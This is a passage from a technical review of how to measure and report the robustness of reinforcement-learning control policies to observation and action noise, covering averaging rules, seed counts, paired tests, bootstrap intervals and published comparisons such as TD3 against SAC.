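With scores normalized to the best method on each task, TERL scored 0.89 at action noise 0.30, which is 1.6 times RPC's 0.56 and 2.4 times LZ-SAC's 0.37. The two tables show where these leads come from.

| TERL compared with | Clean gain | Ratio of retained fractions | Noisy gain at action noise 0.30 |
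|---|---|---|---|
| RPC | 1.61 | 0.99 | 1.60 |
| SAC | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| LZ-SAC | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.44 |

TERL's entire lead over RPC was already present without noise, as was almost all of its lead over SAC. Only LZ-SAC lost clearly more performance to noise than TERL did.

You et al. conclude that TERL is more robust than the other methods. The results support choosing a TERL policy for a noisy robot of this kind, but they are weak evidence that predictable actions reduce the loss from noise. TERL's retained percentage is at most 2.2 points above SAC's and 1.0 point above RPC's, and RPC retains more than TERL at the highest level of each noise type. The retained percentages have no confidence intervals. The action-noise grid ends before TERL, RPC or SAC has lost much more than a tenth of its score, so it doesn't show which of them would collapse first.

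Much of TERL's clean gain over RPC comes from Humanoid Walk and H1 Walk, which RPC hardly learned. On the other four tasks, RPC's average share of the best score is 0.85, so TERL's clean gain is 1.17 on those tasks, compared with 1.61 on all six. Humanoid Walk and H1 Walk also contribute almost nothing to LZ-SAC's retained percentage, which in effect describes only the four tasks that LZ-SAC could perform.

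### Averaging gains over environments

The way a paper averages over tasks can matter more than the noise. Suppose a method raises Hopper's return under noise from 400 to 1,200 and lowers HalfCheetah's from 8,000 to 7,200. The mean raw return stays at 4,200, but the ratios to the baseline are 3.0 and 0.9, which average to a 95% improvement. If returns are instead normalized so that a random policy with zero return scores 0 and reference returns of 3,000 for Hopper and 10,000 for HalfCheetah score 1, the mean rises from 0.47 to 0.56, a 20% improvement.

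| Way of averaging | Calculation | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of percentages | (200% − 10%) / 2 | +95% |
| Geometric mean of ratios | √(3.0 × 0.9) = 1.64 | +64% |
| Ratio of mean normalized scores | 0.56 / 0.467 | +20% |
| Ratio of pooled returns | 8,400 / 8,400 | 0% |

Pooling returns across tasks makes sense when a point is worth the same on every task. This is roughly true in the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode has a maximum return of 1,000. On the Gymnasium robots, the pooled result mostly reflects performance on HalfCheetah, because its returns are the largest.

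The mean of percentages gives the average improvement per task relative to this particular baseline, so the ranking of two methods can depend on which one is the baseline. If method A doubles B's return on one task and halves it on another, the mean ratio of A to B is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. The mean ratio of B to A is also 1.25, so by this measure each method beats the other by 25%.

**The geometric mean** is 1.0 in both directions in that case. It also preserves the split into two factors, because the geometric mean of the noisy gains equals the geometric mean of the clean gains times that of the ratios of retained fractions. It is therefore a good default for noise tests with positive returns, but it has no meaning when a return is zero or negative, and one ratio near zero pulls the whole average down. The choice of mean can change the result substantially, as in *POISE*, whose smoothness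 gain is 5.9 times by the arithmetic mean and 4.5 times by the geometric mean.

Normalized scores can handle negative returns if you average the differences between scores rather than their ratios. Their weakness is that the reference returns act as weights. With a reference of 6,000 for Hopper, the example's 20% gain would shrink to 6%.

A baseline that fails on a task inflates any average of ratios. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of training algorithms and compared the best rewritten version with the original. For SAC on 17 tasks, the gains ranged from 0.9% to a factor of 363, on a task where the baseline earned 5 points. The paper's headline figure is the median gain, 39.8%. The geometric mean is about 150%, and the arithmetic mean is about 3,000%. These are returns measured without added noise. Noise makes the problem worse because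 many baselines have returns close to zero near the noise level where performance collapses.

The strength of the baseline also matters. On nine of those tasks, Li and colleagues repeated the search from a stronger open-source version of SAC, which scored 11,002 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,094 for their own version. The median gain on the nine tasks was 20.1% over their own version and 2.6% over the stronger one. A noise test also needs a well-tuned baseline, because a weak one inflates the gain both with and without noise.

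None of these averages replaces the results for each task. In the Hopper and HalfCheetah example, a reader learns more from "three times better on one robot and 10% worse on the other" than from any of the four averages.

### Normalizing to the best method

Dividing each score by the best method's score on that task, as You and colleagues do, requires no outside reference returns. But adding or removing a method can change the reference. In their clean results, SAC averages 0.80 and RPC 0.62, so SAC leads by 29%. Without TERL, SAC would have the best score on five tasks and RPC on one. The averages would rise to 0.98 and 0.71, and SAC would lead by 39%, even though neither method's returns had changed.

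When scores are normalized to the best score on each task, adding a method can even reverse the order of two others. Suppose A scores 100 and 50 on two tasks and B scores 60 and 100. Normalized to the better of the two, A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.80. Now add a method C that scores 50 and 400. The best score on the second task rises to 400, so A's average falls to 0.56 and B's to 0.43, which puts A ahead.

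Normalizing scores with fixed references lets anyone add another method later without changing the published scores. *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) normalizes its Gym scores with a random policy at 0 and a TD3 agent with enlarged networks at 1. The larger networks give the TD3 agent about as many adjustable weights as the methods being compared with it.

### Episodes are not training runs

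*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to one rat in a maze. Running the same rat fifty times describes that rat precisely but gives little information about the subspecies. Comparing two algorithms therefore requires policies from many training seeds, and extra test episodes only partly substitute for more seeds.

With S training seeds and E test episodes per seed, the variance of a method's mean return is

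s²_seed / S + s²_episode / (S · E).

s_seed is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean returns, and s_episode is the standard deviation of single-episode returns around their policy's mean. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. The table uses s_seed = 600 and s_episode = 900.

| Training seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error of the mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 297 |
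| 5 | 100 | 271 |
| 10 | 10 | 210 |
| 20 | 10 | 148 |

Running ten times as many episodes per seed lowers the standard error by 9%, while doubling the number of seeds lowers it by 29%. With five seeds, the standard error would still be 268 even with unlimited episodes. Treating the 50 episodes from five seeds as 50 independent results gives a standard error of 153, about half the true value, which makes the interval about half as wide as it should be.

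A tester can calculate the standard error without estimating the two spreads separately, by averaging the episodes of each seed, taking the standard deviation of those S averages, and dividing it by √S. Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) compute their error bars this way in *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, using ten seeds with ten test episodes each. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models, also treats the training seed as the unit of replication and warns that its 200 evaluation questions do not count as 200 independent seeds.

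The standard error has to be recomputed at every noise level. Near the level where performance collapses, some policies still walk while others fall immediately, so the spread across seeds is usually much larger than in the clean test.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

If each method has a standard error of 297, the difference between two independent methods has a standard error of 297 × √2 = 420. The 300-point lead in the first example, 1,800 against 1,500, would be smaller than one standard error of the difference.

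With only five runs per group, identical algorithms can appear to perform differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained TRPO, an older policy-training algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A t-test comparing the groups, averaged over the course of training, gave p = 0.0016. A valid test gives a p-value this small in about one of every 600 comparisons of identical algorithms, so either the split was very unlucky or the runs violated the test's assumptions. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that such violations make the stated error rates wrong for both the t-test and the bootstrap test.

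With few seeds, a test can also miss real differences. After a five-seed comparison found no significant difference, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimated the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size. In each of 4,000 simulated experiments, the paper drew results at random from each method's five seeds, multiplied the baseline's draws by 1.5 and applied the rank-based Mann-Whitney U test. The test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When the experiment was rerun with fifteen seeds, the difference was significant against every baseline.

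A pilot experiment can replace guesswork about the number. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation s of the difference per seed, and deciding on the smallest improvement Δ that would matter. For a power of 80% at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

number of seeds ≈ 7.85 · (s / Δ)².

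In the example above, a single seed's average over ten episodes has a standard deviation of 664, so the difference between two independent seeds has a standard deviation of 939. Detecting a difference of 600 points takes about 20 seeds per method, and detecting 300 points takes about 77. Few noise tests use that many. A comparison with five seeds can support only claims about large gains.

### Paired seeds and the limit at five

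If each of the method's runs pairs naturally with a baseline run, a tester can analyze the difference within each pair. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* notes that *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends such paired comparisons. Whether they help depends on what the paired runs have in common.

Pairing helps most when both versions start from the same trained policy. If the method is a filter that smooths the actions of a finished TD3 policy, each pair is one policy with and without the filter, and differences between training runs largely cancel out. Two separate training runs that share only a seed number may have almost nothing in common once their networks learn from different data. If the runs are uncorrelated, pairing makes the 95% interval 20% wider with five seeds per method, because the multiplier is 2.78 for a paired difference and 2.31 for independent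 groups.

The sign-flip test is a common test for paired runs. If the two methods perform equally well, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test goes through every combination of signs and finds the share whose sum is at least as far from zero as the observed sum. With five seeds there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The observed combination and the one with every sign reversed always count, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and five seeds can't reach p < 0.05 however large the gain. With six seeds the smallest possible p-value is 0.031.

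*TwinJEPA* (You and Du, 2026) illustrates this limit. It adds a training signal to a method that learns control from a fixed dataset and compares the two versions on matched seeds. On a four-legged robot, the average return rose from 559.4 to 599.8, and all five seeds improved. The 95% bootstrap interval for the gain, +20.6 to +60.3, excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave a p-value of exactly 0.0625.

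Neither figure is conclusive. A bootstrap interval from five values is too narrow, because the resampled values can't vary more than the five originals. A t-interval would run from roughly +9 to +72, which still excludes zero but assumes the differences are normally distributed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* explains that equal means are not enough for the sign-flip test. The paired differences must also be independent and symmetric around zero, or the two results in each pair must be interchangeable. The evidence from the four-legged robot is encouraging, but a sixth or seventh seed would have been more useful than a different test.

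### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposes two now widely used tools for evaluating results across many tasks. It criticizes comparing mean or median scores from a few runs without any measure of uncertainty. A few extreme runs can dominate the mean, while the median ignores how large the scores on either side of it are.

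The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean and the median. The tester pools the normalized scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.5, the mean is 1.10 and the IQM is the average of the middle four, 0.95. The choice of average also affects the size of a method's gain. Liu and colleagues tested their method on five Gym tasks, and its gain after 500,000 training steps was 13% by the mean and 21% by the IQM.

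If up to a quarter of a method's policies collapse under noise, the IQM may discard exactly those runs, so the method can score the same as one whose policies all survive. Reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of runs next to the IQM shows the difference.

The stratified bootstrap supplies the interval. "Stratified" means that the resampling takes place separately within each task, so every resampled experiment contains the same tasks and the same number of runs per task. For a noisy gain, it works as follows:

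1. For each task and method, draw S training seeds at random from the S available, with replacement. Each drawn seed brings its whole noise curve with it.
2. Compute the mean return of each method at each noise level, then the gains, then their average over tasks.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the seeds are paired, step 1 resamples pairs. Resampling episodes instead of seeds would repeat the mistake of treating episodes as independent training runs. Results should also be averaged over seeds before ratios are computed, because the ratio for a single seed becomes enormous when that seed's baseline policy has a return near zero.

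Gao and colleagues applied the IQM to 12 control tasks with ten seeds each, so it averages the middle 60 of 120 runs. SAC had an IQM of 0.904, with an interval from 0.880 to 0.924. TD3 had 0.796 (0.746 to 0.837), and their own method, AA-PDA, had 0.749 (0.699 to 0.794). The intervals of TD3 and AA-PDA overlap, but that alone doesn't show that the two methods are equal. The relevant interval is the one for the difference (TD3 minus AA-PDA), which runs from about −0.02 to 0.11 if the two estimates are independent, so it's unclear from these data which method is better.

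These intervals account for the randomness of training on the tasks tested. They don't account for how results might differ on other tasks, since the resampling always uses the same ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also warns that the intervals are too narrow with only three runs per task.

### Picking the level after seeing the results

A noise test measures a gain at every noise level for both kinds of noise, and reporting only the largest can make chance look like an improvement. Suppose the method and the baseline are equally good, and the measured gain has a standard error of 14% at each of six levels. If the errors were independent, the largest of the six gains would average +18%. The errors are correlated because the same policies are tested at every level, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the largest gain would average +13%.

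Significance tests have the same problem. Six independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 26% of the time. Holm's correction addresses this by requiring the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. For six noise levels, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0083, which a sign-flip test can reach only with at least eight seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's correction within groups of up to 150 tests.

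A cleaner solution is to choose one main score before the test, such as the area under the noise curve or the gain at a noise level taken from a data sheet. The report then gives full results at the other levels as background. If the tester doesn't know which level matters, they can find it with a few pilot seeds and measure the gain there on new ones. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends choosing an algorithm's settings in one experiment and running the comparison in a second.

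Selection can also affect a comparison through which runs are reported and how methods are tuned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticizes papers that report only the best few of several training runs. Gao and colleagues note that the software library they used publishes each run's maximum test return over training, but they average the last five evaluations instead. They tuned their method only on Hopper and Walker2d and kept those settings for the other ten tasks.

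Li and colleagues, by contrast, evaluate five finalist programs on three seeds each, then report the highest scorer and its gain from that same evaluation. If five equally good programs had a standard deviation across seeds of 800 points, the best three-seed average would be about 540 points above their true mean on average, whereas the published gain on Ant was 53 points. On another task, moving an object with a robot arm, the winning program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on its three seeds, so the published 141-fold gain comes from one lucky run. Evaluating each winning program again on new seeds would remove the selection bias from both gains.

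### What to report

The table lists the minimum that a reader needs to check a claimed gain under noise.

| Item | What to print | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | Number per method and task, with failed runs included | Selection of the best runs |
| Test episodes | Number per seed and noise level | Episodes counted as independent runs |
| Returns | Mean return of each method on each task at every level, including zero | Averages that hide a loss on one robot |
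| Gain | Clean gain, ratio of retained fractions and noisy gain | A clean gain presented as robustness |
| Averaging | The rule, chosen in advance, and any reference returns | A rule that suits the result |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for the gain, resampled over seeds | Gains within the range of chance |
| Pairing | What the paired runs share, and their correlation | Precision that the pairs don't provide |
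| Tuning | Tasks, seeds and effort spent on the method and on the baseline | A weak baseline |
| Main score | The noise level or summary score named before the test | The largest of many gains |

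## What published noise tests have found

In most published tests, noise on a policy's observations lowers its return more than noise of equal σ on its actions. The findings are far less consistent on which training algorithm is most robust to noise, and results for a single algorithm vary widely from task to task.

### Observation noise against action noise

The clearest numbers come from Gu and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests of PPO, and Wibowo and colleagues later listed the returns. The policy was trained without noise, and its return when tested without noise was 5,751.

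| PPO on HalfCheetah | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Return under observation noise | 901 (16% of clean) | 616 (11%) |
| Return under action noise | 3,790 (66%) | 3,072 (53%) |

Both noise levels are too high for the small-error theory, which predicts that the loss grows with σ² and so would increase by a factor of 2.25 between σ = 0.10 and σ = 0.15. The loss from action noise grew by a factor of only 1.37, from 1,961 to 2,679 points. The loss from observation noise hardly grew, because little return was left to lose. The collapse under observation noise must happen somewhere below σ = 0.10, a range this test did not cover. Wibowo and colleagues treat the figures as descriptive and draw no conclusions about statistical significance.

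Observation noise also hurts performance more than action noise on other robots and with another algorithm. In the trajectory-entropy tests by You and colleagues, SAC at σ = 0.10 kept 97.6% of its score under action noise and 77.7% under observation noise. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SAC agents trained with the noise. On a running quadruped and a walking humanoid, even mild observation noise seriously reduced performance, while action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels.

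However, the same σ can cause different amounts of disturbance in actions and observations. A torque error has to overcome the robot's inertia before it moves anything, whereas a reading error enters the policy at full size. According to the plasticity study, noise magnitudes should therefore not be compared across the two channels.

The scaling of the noise may also matter. Ahn and colleagues scaled the noise to the spread of each reading, and their PPO policies on Hopper lost no performance at 0.1. Hopper and HalfCheetah are different robots, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling, but it is a reason to distrust general statements about "observation noise of 0.1".

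### The shape of the disturbance

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) also conclude, in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, that policies withstand action disturbances better than observation disturbances, but their detailed results are less uniform.

One study trained four algorithms to balance a pole on a moving cart, with no disturbances added during training. Two were PPO and SAC, and the other two, RARL and RAP, train a policy against learned opponents that push on the system. RARL uses one opponent and RAP uses a group. Each trained policy then ran for 25 episodes of at most 250 steps, always from the same starting state, at rising levels of five kinds of disturbance.

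| Disturbance | On the actions | On the observations |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (a fresh random error at every step) | Small losses for all four algorithms | Small losses for all four algorithms |
| Step (a constant error from the third step onward) | PPO nearly perfect up to 5 newtons; SAC fails much earlier | Steep losses once the policy can no longer balance the pole; PPO best overall |
| Impulse (an error that lasts two steps) | Sharp losses | Almost no effect, even at very high magnitudes |
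| Sawtooth wave | PPO holds up best, SAC loses the most | Score quickly falls to zero |
| Triangle wave | Slightly worse than the sawtooth | Score falls to zero even earlier |

White noise, the disturbance used in most noise tests, had about the same effect whether it was added to the observations or the actions. With impulses, the policies tolerated errors in the observations better than errors in the actions. The paper's conclusion about the difference between observation and action noise therefore depends mainly on its results for periodic waves.

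A slow wave in the readings adds a lasting error that a policy cannot average out. An impulse on the observations misleads the policy for two steps, after which the readings are correct again. But an impulse on the actions physically pushes the system and can tip the pole too far to recover.

The study's score understates the damage from noise. Each step earns exp(−cost), where the cost grows with the squared distance from the goal and the squared control force, and Glossop and colleagues divide the sum by the number of steps in the episode. As with the tracking error on stairs in *Myodyssey*, the average leaves out everything after a failure, so a fall lowers the score far less than it would lower a plain return.

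The supplementary experiments instead use the root-mean-square distance from the goal, where lower is better. PPO scored 0.22 without disturbance, 0.20 with action noise drawn from N(0, 1) and 0.26 with N(0, 3), both in newtons. Random pushes of at most 1 newton on the pole raised the error to 20. The pole weighs a tenth as much as the cart, and the motor can correct the pole only by moving the cart, so forces measured in the same unit can have very different effects.

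Another supplementary test added noise to PPO's observations and actions together. The mean error rose from 0.18 to 2.5, with a standard deviation of 6.0. Errors cannot be negative, so with a spread that wide, a few runs probably failed badly while most did well. Action noise alone had done almost no harm, so observation noise is the more likely cause, although the combined test cannot prove it.

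Several studies of simulated robots have found that observation noise does more harm than action noise at equal σ. Only one study, on cart-pole, has found that white noise has the same effect whether it is added to actions or observations. The distinction between brief and lasting errors also comes from that study alone, but it has a simple physical explanation and probably carries over to other tasks.

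### TD3 against SAC

The largest direct comparison is *ARCUS-H* (2026), Karim Zinebi's program for testing policies trained with Stable-Baselines3 under several kinds of stress. Zinebi released a first version as a preprint in March 2026 and later announced a larger evaluation in a forum post. The larger evaluation covers 51 combinations of algorithm and environment, with ten seeds each and 979,200 episodes in total. Under observation noise, SAC collapsed in 92.5% of cases and TD3 in 61.0%.

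Each run in the original design has 40 episodes without stress, 40 with stress and 40 after it. The program combines five measures of behaviour, such as competence and consistency, into one stability score. It uses the scores from the unstressed episodes to set a threshold for that run, chosen so that about 5% of normal behaviour would trigger a false alarm. A score beyond the threshold counts as a "collapse", whether or not the robot fell or lost a set share of its return. In the larger evaluation, Zinebi measured a false-alarm rate of about 6.1%.

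Such a threshold is stricter for steady policies than for erratic ones. If one policy's stability score normally varies by 0.01 and another's by 0.10, a drop of 0.05 under noise counts as a collapse only for the first. If SAC and TD3 policies differ in how steady they are without noise, part of the gap between 92.5% and 61.0% could come from the thresholds. The collapse rates also don't measure how much return either algorithm lost.

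A related problem affects one of the original stress tests, which reverses the sign of the reward. A reviewer in the *ARCUS-H* forum discussion pointed out that a frozen policy never receives the reward, so the reversal cannot change its actions. Zinebi agreed that the test alters only the logged reward and promised to classify it separately. The first version reports collapse rates for this test, so a policy can be counted as collapsed while behaving exactly as before. The observation-noise result does not have this particular flaw, because noisy readings change the actions.

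Zinebi also reports a pilot with 47 combinations, which gave nearly the same rates (90.2% and 61.1%). The pilot is weak confirmation because the same author measured both sets of rates with the same program. No independent group has repeated the comparison.

The *ARCUS-H* post attributes TD3's advantage to the smoothing noise in its critic target and attributes SAC's weakness to its entropy bonus, which rewards a wide spread of actions. It reports no experiment that separates these features from the many other differences between the two algorithms. Training TD3 without the smoothing, and SAC with several weights on the bonus, would test these explanations directly.

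TD3's target policy smoothing tends to flatten the critic, and a flatter critic can make a policy more sensitive to its observations. SAC's entropy bonus also favours flat regions of the critic, so the argument for expecting SAC to be fragile could also apply to TD3.

*Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) reports the opposite ranking in a transport simulation that compares SAC, TD3 and DDPG at rising levels of test noise. Rewards are negative, so a score closer to zero is better. The best SAC version scored −322,800 at σ = 1.0 and −554,200 at σ = 2.0. At σ = 2.0, the best TD3 and DDPG scores were between about −1,220,000 and −1,270,000, more than three times as bad as at low noise.

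SAC also led by a factor of two to four at every noise level, so part of its advantage did not depend on heavy noise. Two unusually good results, −492,000 and −634,000, interrupted the decline in TD3's scores. These swings suggest that the ranking would be more reliable with more training seeds.

The two evaluations used different tasks, noise and scores, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Together they give no basis for preferring TD3 or SAC in general. Gu and colleagues found that SAC's return on HalfCheetah fell under disturbance too, but they did not test TD3 there. In the cart-pole study, SAC was slightly better than PPO under small constant errors but failed sooner as the errors grew, so the ranking of two algorithms can reverse as the disturbance increases.

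*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* tested only TD3 under action noise, using ten seeds to compare the ordinary algorithm with a version whose added penalty made training much steadier. Ordinary TD3's performance declined slightly less as noise increased, although its results varied widely between seeds. The paper had expected the penalty to help under noise as well, and it calls ordinary TD3's resilience incidental. Steadier training therefore did not guarantee a policy that tolerates action noise better.

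### The same algorithm on different tasks

In *HypEMBER*, Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026) trained TD3 and four other algorithms without noise on two control problems from fluid dynamics. They then added Gaussian measurement noise of up to 40% of the signal and ran 20 test episodes per training seed. TD3 held its performance up to 20% noise on one problem but lost performance starting at 5% on the other.

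TD3 did better on the problem that uses the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts and thin liquid films that behaves chaotically without control. The policy reads eight sensors along a line and sets eight actuators to hold the whole field at zero. In the harder problem, the policy steers a particle through two rotating vortices to a target. It observes the distance to the target in each direction, the local rotation of the flow and two other numbers that describe the flow.

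Two features of the vortex task probably explain the difference. The first is its strong flow. The horizontal current can reach a speed of about 1.26, while the controller can add at most 0.4 in each direction. A wrong command near a fast current can send the particle off course, and the policy may need a long detour to bring it back. Botteghi and colleagues found that their method's critics disagreed most in these fast regions.

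The other feature is that an episode ends when the particle comes within about 0.07 of the target, in a domain two units wide and one unit high. Until then, the particle collects a penalty at every step, for up to 800 steps. A small reading error near the target can make it miss and keep collecting penalties. In Hopper, by contrast, a fall ends the episode early and the robot loses its future rewards, but both effects make the noise curve equally abrupt.

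In one example, SUNRISE, a method that trains several SAC agents together, scored −8.8 without noise and −629.8 with 40% measurement noise, from the same start and to the same target. The noisy run probably missed the target. In an example episode on the flame-front problem, 20% noise lowered SUNRISE's score by only 11.4 points, from −59.4 to −70.8. The noise levels differ, so these examples are only illustrations.

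TD3 also had the worst training reward of the five algorithms on both problems. It scored −207.9 on the flame-front problem, where the best algorithm scored −70.4, and −76.5 on the vortex problem, where the best scored −28.6. The 5% threshold therefore applies to a TD3 policy that had learned the vortex task rather poorly. A better-tuned TD3 agent might tolerate more noise.

It is also unclear whether "5%" means 5% of each reading or 5% of a typical reading. The test is much easier in the first case, because the noise almost vanishes near the target, where the distance reading approaches zero.

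Across the published tests, noise tolerance varies with the task. The drag-reduction policy of Paris and colleagues kept working with noise several times larger than the variation in its pressure readings, far more than TD3 tolerated in the vortices. The first version of *ARCUS-H* reports collapse rates of 66–84% on MuJoCo tasks and 33–69% on simpler control tasks. It included only two MuJoCo environments, and its rates have the weaknesses described above. Still, all three sources give reason not to apply a noise threshold from one task to another.

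### Policies trained from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a stored dataset of another agent's steps and never interacts with the simulator during training. Noise could be especially harmful to the resulting policy because it can push the robot into states that the dataset does not contain.

*DR-SAC* introduces a version of SAC designed for environments that may differ from the training data, and compares it with ordinary SAC, DDPG and other algorithms. In the main comparisons, every algorithm was trained on data collected by a TD3 agent. DR-SAC had the highest returns when random actions replaced some of the policy's own.

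The test is useful mainly because all the policies had the same clean return of 500, so any difference under noise comes entirely from the share of return each policy retained. Many other comparisons are harder to interpret because the policies' clean returns also differ. Under observation noise with σ of 0.2 and 0.3, DR-SAC's return was more than 75% higher than that of SAC and DDPG. If noise did not raise DR-SAC's return above 500, SAC and DDPG kept at most 57% of their clean return.

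These results show that ordinary offline policies can lose a large share of their return under noise, and that policies with equal clean returns can perform very differently under it. They do not show that learning from a dataset caused the weakness. Testing for that cause would require training the same algorithm offline and in the simulator to the same clean return, then testing both policies under the same noise.

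### Does clean return predict return under noise?

The forum post on *ARCUS-H* reports that return explains little of the variance in stability, but its headline figure needs correction. The headline gives the explained share as 3.7%, while the text below it gives 5.7% and a correlation of 0.240. The square of 0.240 is about 0.058, which fits 5.7% but not 3.7%. The abstract of the larger release also gives 5.7%.

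The uncertainty in the correlation is probably larger than reported. The 255 observations come from 51 combinations of algorithm and environment, so each combination appears to count five times. Treating all 255 as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.35, close to the published one. With only 51 independent observations, the interval would be about −0.04 to 0.48, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderately strong one.

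Pooling 12 environments also makes the correlation less useful for choosing a policy for one robot. That choice depends on whether the better of two policies stays better under noise, but a correlation across environments mixes this comparison with differences between tasks, such as an easy balancing task and a running robot. The correlation could be near zero even if the better policy always stayed ahead within each task.

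The stability score also differs from return under noise because it compares each policy's behaviour with its own behaviour without noise, much as the retained fraction does. A high clean return helps a policy's return under noise even if it doesn't predict that fraction. In the trajectory-entropy tests, for example, the four methods ranked in the same order at action noise of 0.30 as without noise. Three lost similar shares of their scores, and the fourth, which lost more, was already last.

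A policy with a lower clean return overtakes a stronger one under noise only if it keeps enough more of its return to make up the difference. If policy A starts with 25% more return than policy B and keeps 60% of it, B has to keep more than 75% to score higher. A gap that large is unlikely at low noise, when both policies keep nearly all of their return, but it can open quickly near the noise level where one of them collapses.

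In the flame-front tests of Botteghi and colleagues, HypeRL, a variant of TD3 that adapts its network weights to the physical system, had the best training reward, −70.4. HypEMBER, which combines the same idea with several policies and critics, had −82.9. HypeRL did well up to about 10% noise, but HypEMBER did better beyond that because of how it handles uncertainty. Someone comparing the methods without noise would have chosen the wrong one for a system with poor sensors.

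There is still little evidence for such reversals. In Ahn and colleagues' Hopper tests, PPO and its smoothed version also appeared to swap rank as noise increased, but the uncertainty was larger than the differences between them. The DR-SAC comparison is the strongest evidence that clean return can miss important differences, because the policies had similar returns without noise and very different returns with it. Clean return is therefore a reasonable guide when noise is low and the clean gap is large. When the gap is small or the expected noise is close to the level at which a policy fails, choosing between policies requires a noise test.

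## Changes that make policies hold up better

When a policy loses too much return under noise, its designer can train it differently or denoise its observations. Most published remedies are better at smoothing a robot's movements than at preserving its return under noise, and several papers measure only smoothness.

Those papers usually report a smoothness score. It splits the sequence of motor commands in an episode into frequencies and adds up their strengths, with more weight on the fast ones:

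sm = (2/T²) · Σ f · |â_f|.

T is the number of steps, and |â_f| is the strength of the command signal at frequency f. Jittery commands score higher than slow swings, so a lower score is better.

A low score in a clean run doesn't guarantee tolerance to noise. Between two steps, the command changes by roughly

J · (change in the state) + J · (change in the noise),

where J is the policy's Jacobian. The score of a clean run reflects only the first term, in the one direction in which the robot is already moving. Sensor noise pushes the readings in every direction, and the policy may react strongly in some that a clean run never tests.

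### Training with noise

The most direct remedy is to add the expected noise during training so that the policy learns to cope with it. The one-variable controller x′ = x − k(x + η) + ε shows what successful training would achieve. Setting the derivative of the variance of x to zero gives the best gain k:

r k² + k − 1 = 0, with r = σ_o²/σ_a².

The table compares the best gains for three levels of observation noise. Action noise is 0.1 in both variance columns, and the clean cost again comes from a noise-free episode that starts at x = 1.

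| Observation noise in training | Best gain k | Clean cost | Variance tested at σ_o = 0.1 | Variance tested at σ_o = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0200 | 0.1000 |
| 0.1 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.0162 | 0.0520 |
| 0.3 | 0.282 | 2.06 | 0.0223 | 0.0354 |

Each controller outperforms the others at the observation-noise level it was designed for, but controllers designed for more noise perform worse when there is none. The controller designed for a noise level of 0.3 is worse at 0.1 than the one designed without observation noise, so overestimating the sensor error can do more harm than ignoring it. With action noise alone, r is zero and the best gain is 1 at every noise level, so training with motor noise would not change this controller.

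These figures apply if training finds the best gain, but in practice noise also makes learning harder. Khraishi and Okhrati showed this by training TD3, SAC and PPO for a million steps on five MuJoCo tasks, with 15 types of disturbance at six noise rates, and scoring every policy without noise. The table shows the returns, averaged over five seeds, of TD3 policies trained with Gaussian observation noise of σ = 1.0 on some share of the steps.

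| Share of noisy steps | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,124 | 6,323 | 5,280 | 2,597 | 274 |
| Hopper | 2,935 | 1,910 | 458 | 294 | 162 |
| Walker2d | 4,016 | 2,416 | 478 | 358 | 288 |

Noise on just one step in a hundred cut the return by 35–40%. These policies had not learned the task properly, so a test under noise could hardly have shown them to be useful.

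Training with very small observation noise, uniform within ±0.001 and applied on half of the steps, raised TD3's average return on all five tasks, by 5.6% on average. This noise is a tenth of the ANYmal robot's joint-angle error and far below its velocity error, so it can't have prepared the policies for realistic sensors. If the gain is real, the noise probably helped by making the training data more varied.

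The larger gains in the study are less convincing. The best of the 90 disturbance settings raised TD3's return on Hopper by 19%, or 565 points. The baseline's five runs had a standard deviation of 906 points, giving a standard error of 405. If all 90 settings were equally good and their errors were independent and normal, the highest average would be about 1,000 points too high by chance. The limit on Hopper's returns would reduce this figure, but chance could still explain the whole gain. The study measured every final score in a clean environment, so none of the gains is evidence of robustness to noise.

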